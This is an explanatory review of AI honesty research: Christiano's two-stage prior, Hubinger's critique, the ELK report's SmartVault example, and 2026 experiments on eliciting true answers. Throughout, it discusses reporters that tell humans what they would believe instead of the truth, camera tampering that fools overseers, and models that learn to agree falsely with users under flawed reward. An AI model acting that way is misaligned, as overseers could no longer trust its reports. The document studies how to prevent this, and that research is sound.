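Hubinger's proposed solution is a version of H_understands that doesn't refer to the human model. It only has to pick out a reasonably large set of questions that people should always answer correctly, such as questions about "basic" facts about the world, rather than every question people can answer. A model of a person who understands nothing would get these wrong, so it would no longer pass. Hubinger wrote that finding a simple definition of "basic" without using a human model "doesn't actually seem that difficult".

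Earlier in the same post, he says that an H_understands independent of the model would presumably take a large number of bits. The difference may be that a test for basic facts can leave out most questions. But it still has to be right about the questions it includes, on every possible input. "Is there anyone in the server room?" looks like a basic question. If an intruder has edited the footage, people will get it wrong, and a test that requires agreement there will reject the correct human model. To avoid this, the test has to recognise situations in which people would be fooled, and it's hard to see how it could do that without knowing something about people.

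A second difficulty is that facts may be basic only from a human point of view. Christiano's follow-up to his proposal, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, considers an AI whose world model differs from the human one. The follow-up treats natural language as having a simple meaning in terms of the human's world model, so "Is there a cat in the room?" has a straightforward answer given what the person believes. If the AI represents the room as particles, or in some way that has no human equivalent, θ1 may need many bits to specify which of the AI's internal statements are about cats and rooms. Some of these bits might overlap with f+, which has to translate the same words. Hubinger doesn't work out how many would not overlap.

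A cautious test could avoid both difficulties by covering only a few plain questions, but it would save fewer bits. If agreement about basic facts determined 7,000 of the 10,000 bits in the honest head, the intended model would still be 3,000 bits behind, before counting the bits needed for the test. The test therefore has to be short, cover enough of the language and leave out every case where people are mistaken. That may be possible, but the post doesn't give enough detail to support Hubinger's confidence that it is easy.

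### Hubinger's verdict

Hubinger described the choice between the two versions as "pick your poison". The dataset conditioning problem seemed essentially fatal to Christiano's original version, and the rocks for brains problem to the dataset-less one. He expected there might be other problems he hadn't found, and developers would still have to turn any successful prior into a quantity that a network can minimise in training. He thought that work should wait until a prior solved the known problems.

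He was still optimistic about the general approach. Working on the proposal had convinced him that models can be trained in far more varied ways than developers normally use, and that looking for fundamentally new ones is extremely valuable. The two-stage procedure may also be useful beyond honesty. *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML*, a later explanation of the idea, describes it as a way to find a problem's second-simplest solution, one meaningfully different from the simplest, and suggests small experiments in image recognition, such as looking for "the second-simplest way to recognize a dog."

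## How the ELK report used and changed these ideas

Five months after Hubinger's post, Christiano and colleagues restated the problem with a simpler example. In it, an AI system called the SmartVault protects a diamond by operating a building full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. Its main part is a *predictor*, a model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

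Some actions lead to good footage for the wrong reason, such as replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. A predictor that correctly forecasts the misleading footage presumably represents the tampering somewhere in its computation, but people watching the footage can't see it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the model to report facts like this.

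Developers could add a *reporter*, an output head that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would fit that data. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage and the actions. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

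In the ELK report, the direct translator corresponds to Hubinger's intended model and the human simulator to his instrumental model. But the instrumental model looks up its answer in a world model that already contains people, while the human simulator does the human reasoning itself, so it can work even if the predictor contains no model of people.

The ELK report reuses the defender-attacker game as its research method. A *builder* proposes training strategies, and a *breaker* describes plausible cases in which they would produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that a case is inconsistent or implausible, but a single case that the builder can't rule out this way is enough to reject the strategy, however unlikely the case is.

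### Questions with no single honest answer

In the comments on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, the reader who asked about designing a chair also questioned the agreement condition. If f+ and f− have to agree on an open question, which has a huge number of honest answers, f+ must pick the one a person would give. That seems to require predicting the person, which is what f+ was supposed to avoid. It is also unclear when f+ should depart from the human answer. Nobody would trust Alice's answers while someone was blackmailing her, but it is harder to decide whether to trust them when she is only mildly anxious or unusually optimistic.

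Hubinger expected f+ to carry over from narrow questions to open ones, but said the hard part was being confident that a model had learned it. Christiano suggested training f+ on comparisons between pairs of answers, as in the third step of his proposal, and requiring only that f− rate f+'s answers as plausible. AI systems could debate which of several true answers was most useful, while f+ settled the factual points.

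The commenter replied that this mostly moved the problem to the model trained to judge answers, which could learn to predict human judgements instead of judging honestly. Christiano expected many difficulties of this kind, but thought other problems were more likely to make the whole approach fail.

In the comments on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano described the same kind of training as a way to learn when one answer is "unambiguously worse" than another. ELK's formal goal has nearly the same wording. A solution must produce a model that runs about as fast as the original, does its original task about as well, and, when asked a question, gives an answer that it "does not unambiguously 'know' is worse than another answer".

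Christiano and colleagues don't define "know" formally. They ask the breaker for a clear case, in which the question is about something concrete, the model understands the words, and its accurate predictions depend on the fact it denies. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is a clear case, but someone replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is not.

This restriction to narrow questions sets the commenter's objection aside without answering it. The ELK report says there is a good chance that narrow questions would be enough for safety. If people can find out whether they are really safe and healthy, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their future selves.

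### When people and models use different concepts

In Hubinger's analysis, f+ needs many bits because it has to specify language. The ELK report concentrates on a different difficulty, which is that the AI may not represent the world in human concepts. For example, a person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. Translation is easy in this case, because the reporter can find the diamond's coordinates and check which description fits. But if the predictor represents only physical fields, the reporter may have to work up through atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can report anything about a diamond.

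Christiano had raised this problem in his 2021 follow-up on mismatched world models, and had checked whether the two-stage prior would solve it. Let V be the way a person represents the world, and let c be the translation from the AI's world model, W, into V. The honest model has to specify c. The dishonest one has to specify V, but it can save bits because V and W describe the same world. Most of the other bits cancel, so the honest model is at least as probable if

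C(c) ≤ C(V | V and W describe the same world)

Christiano thought the inequality could easily fail. If people arrive at V by looking for a simple picture that predicts what they see, V will be short under a simplicity prior, and there is no similar reason for c to be short. The agreement condition doesn't help, because both models can use it to save bits on the human model, H. Christiano called the argument "kind of shaky" but concluded that his algorithm probably wouldn't work here without changes.

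An appendix to the ELK report gives an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The AI keeps track of cells, while people see objects, which are particular patterns of cells. The direct translator has to store every pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns. The human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly, and with large enough patterns it can be shorter than the direct translator. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an account of a week's work with Christiano on the mismatch problem, used the same setting before the ELK report superseded it.

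A penalty on the reporter's complexity can therefore favour the human simulator. A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues thought choosing the training questions cleverly might overcome it.

### Using the reporter to specify the predictor

The part of the report closest to the 2021 work is a penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator interprets the variables of one particular predictor. It might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense if those variables meant something else. A human simulator reads only the variables that represent the footage and the actions, so its answers would still look sensible if developers changed nearly everything else in the predictor.

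A direct translator therefore contains a lot of information about its predictor. In the authors' phrase, its parameters do "double duty": they define the reporter and also help define the predictor. The number of bits to compare is now

C(reporter) + C(predictor | the reporter works with it)

The second term is the number of bits needed to single out the actual predictor among those the reporter works with. Specifying the translation here saves bits on the whole predictor, which need not contain any people, whereas specifying the honest head in Christiano's 2021 proposal saved bits on the human model, H. The human view of the world comes from the people who judge whether the reporter's answers are plausible.

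Nobody can count all the predictors that work with a reporter, so the algorithm estimates how hard it is to find one:

1. The current predictor generates footage, a person asks a question about it, and the reporter answers. A score measures how implausible the answer looks to the person.
2. Starting from the current predictor, training searches for an alternative that makes this score and the size of its own parameters as small as possible. The alternative doesn't have to predict real footage.
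3. The penalty is the amount by which the current predictor does worse than the alternative on these two measures combined, plus the size of the reporter's parameters.

The penalty is large for a human simulator, because a very simple alternative to the real predictor will do, and smaller for a direct translator, because the alternative needs much of the real predictor's structure. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues describe the algorithm as very similar in structure to the one in Christiano's 2021 proposal, and link to Hubinger's post as a follow-up.

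The estimate can go wrong if the reporter makes the search in step 2 difficult. Training would then miss the simple alternatives, and the penalty would be too small. The ELK report suggests that a real algorithm would have to measure the saving at each small step of training, as Christiano had proposed for the 2021 version.

Another problem arises if the test only checks whether answers fit the generated footage. The simplest alternative is then a predictor that is certain nothing interesting will happen. Almost any reporter, not just a direct translator, can describe an empty room plausibly, so the direct translator loses its advantage.

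Hubinger's event-avoidance attack also meets a condition by making the world simpler, but its simplified world becomes part of the finished model and leads to false answers. The boring predictor is used only for comparison, and it causes trouble by reducing the estimated saving, much as Hubinger's "rocks for brains" human does. The proposed remedy is to also test conditional probabilities, such as how likely an object is to stay where it is from one minute to the next. A predictor that assigns far too low a probability to almost every event would fail those tests.

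### A reporter that memorises the predictor

The counterexample to this penalty is a human simulator that has memorised the predictor. Before answering, it checks a random part of the predictor it is given against the memorised one. If they differ, it gives a nonsensical answer, and otherwise it answers as a person would. The simulator works with only one predictor, so it gets the maximum reward for specificity, and the check adds very little computation.

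It does need extra parameters to store the predictor. That is a serious disadvantage if the predictor is complicated, but some predictors are huge and still simple to describe. For example, a low-level model of physics might track an enormous number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Describing how to translate from atoms to diamonds could take more bits than stating those laws.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct translator takes 10,000 bits to specify and the human simulator takes 6,000. The direct translator can save at most as many bits as it takes to specify, and no more than the whole predictor contains.

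| Predictor | Reporter | Bits for the reporter | Most bits saved | Total with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 bits | Direct translator | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 bits | Human simulator | 6,000 | 0 | 1,006,000 |
| 1,000,000 bits | Memorising simulator | 1,006,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,006,000 |
| 3,000 bits | Direct translator | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 bits | Human simulator | 6,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
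| 3,000 bits | Memorising simulator | 9,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |

The direct translator does best when the predictor is complicated. When the predictor is simple, there isn't enough in it to compress, so the direct translator does worse than even the ordinary human simulator. Memorising saves exactly as many bits as it uses, so it gives no net gain if both count equally. If developers gave the saving more weight than the complexity, memorising would give a net gain, which may be why Christiano and colleagues say that the trade-off between the two must be exactly 1.

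Hubinger had already pointed out that any model can impose a condition on its remaining parameters by using the bits needed to state it. The memorising reporter's condition takes the most bits, because it requires the predictor to be one particular predictor. Hubinger's consistency attack suggests a condition that takes fewer bits. A human simulator could give nonsensical answers unless the predictor passed some short test that few predictors pass. The direct translator could include the same test, but the bits it already saves might then overlap with the bits the test saves, which is the composition problem again.

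### Compressing the reporter

When the predictor is simple and the translation is long, compressing the translation makes more sense. Christiano and colleagues suggest learning part of the reporter and then filling in the rest so that the reporter's answers are consistent with what people know. They call this a generalisation of Christiano's 2021 proposal, used for a fairly different purpose.

The ELK report gives an example in which the predictor models the world in terms of quarks. The first part of the reporter specifies a family of possible definitions of "diamond", rather than exactly which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. A search then looks for a definition in that family under which diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. A few facts may be enough to pick out the right definition, and everything else people know about diamonds should then follow from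 it. The human simulator, by contrast, has to include all of that knowledge.

The human simulator's answers also agree with what people know about diamonds, so the search may find it instead of the direct translator unless the family excludes it. Developers could let training choose the family, but the authors weren't sure that a suitable one exists. They hoped that combining this method with the penalty on unspecific reporters would make the predictor and direct translator together shorter than the predictor and human simulator together.

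The ELK report describes asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent as its most exciting approach. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor represents a coherent world, whereas a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent. The report has no precise definition of such a "reason". ARC, Christiano's organisation, later pursued the idea through *heuristic arguments*, which are formal but fallible explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does.

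### Later theory and experiments

The Alignment Research Center also offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes one proposal that considers two situations with identical footage, one with a diamond and one with a fake. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, while a direct translator can tell them apart, so training could reward reporters for giving more varied answers. However, a human simulator might earn the same reward by inventing differences that people can't check.

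By 2023 Hubinger was working on ways to use predictive models without first solving ELK. The 2021 work had tried to prevent models from predicting people, but he and several co-authors now proposed choosing a model's inputs so that it predicts what people would produce and not what a malign AI would. They considered this the safest known way to get abilities at or slightly above the human level from a model.

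*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) formally defined the problem using causal influence diagrams. These show which facts in an environment affect which others, what an agent can observe when it acts, and what its training rewards. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers don't observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.

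They proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that simulates the evaluation can be as capable as an honest one and earn as much reward. The theorem doesn't show how often training would produce such an agent. It also doesn't rule out Christiano's two-stage prior or the penalties in the ELK report, which depend on a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

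Nobody appears to have published an implementation of the two-stage prior. Experimenters have instead tested simpler ways of getting models to give true answers where human supervision is unreliable. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of these on Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one method, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the probe to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem.

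To make this harder, they marked one of the two solutions at random, for example by adding that a character in the prompt agreed with it. A probe that detects agreement instead of truth makes the same kind of mistake as a human simulator. Performance fell most when the added feature was most prominent in the model's internal activity. In a separate test on politicians' statements, most methods detected political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. No method did reliably well across the tests, and combining methods helped only partly.

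In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had more success by telling a model how unreliable its feedback was. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed. Each prompt included a label describing how easily that evaluator could be swayed. In testing, they used a label the model had never seen in training, which described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all.

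| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Flawed reward, no labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Flawed reward, shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Flawed reward, correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Each average for the trained models covers nine runs. With correct labels, the model learned to follow the label in six runs and kept agreeing with users in three. The method also relied on conditions that ELK does not assume. Whenever s was below 1, the flawed reward still favoured the honest answer, so the test label extended a pattern that the model had already seen. Harris and colleagues also knew exactly how the evaluator went wrong and could describe it in the prompt, whereas nobody in the SmartVault example knows which footage is misleading.
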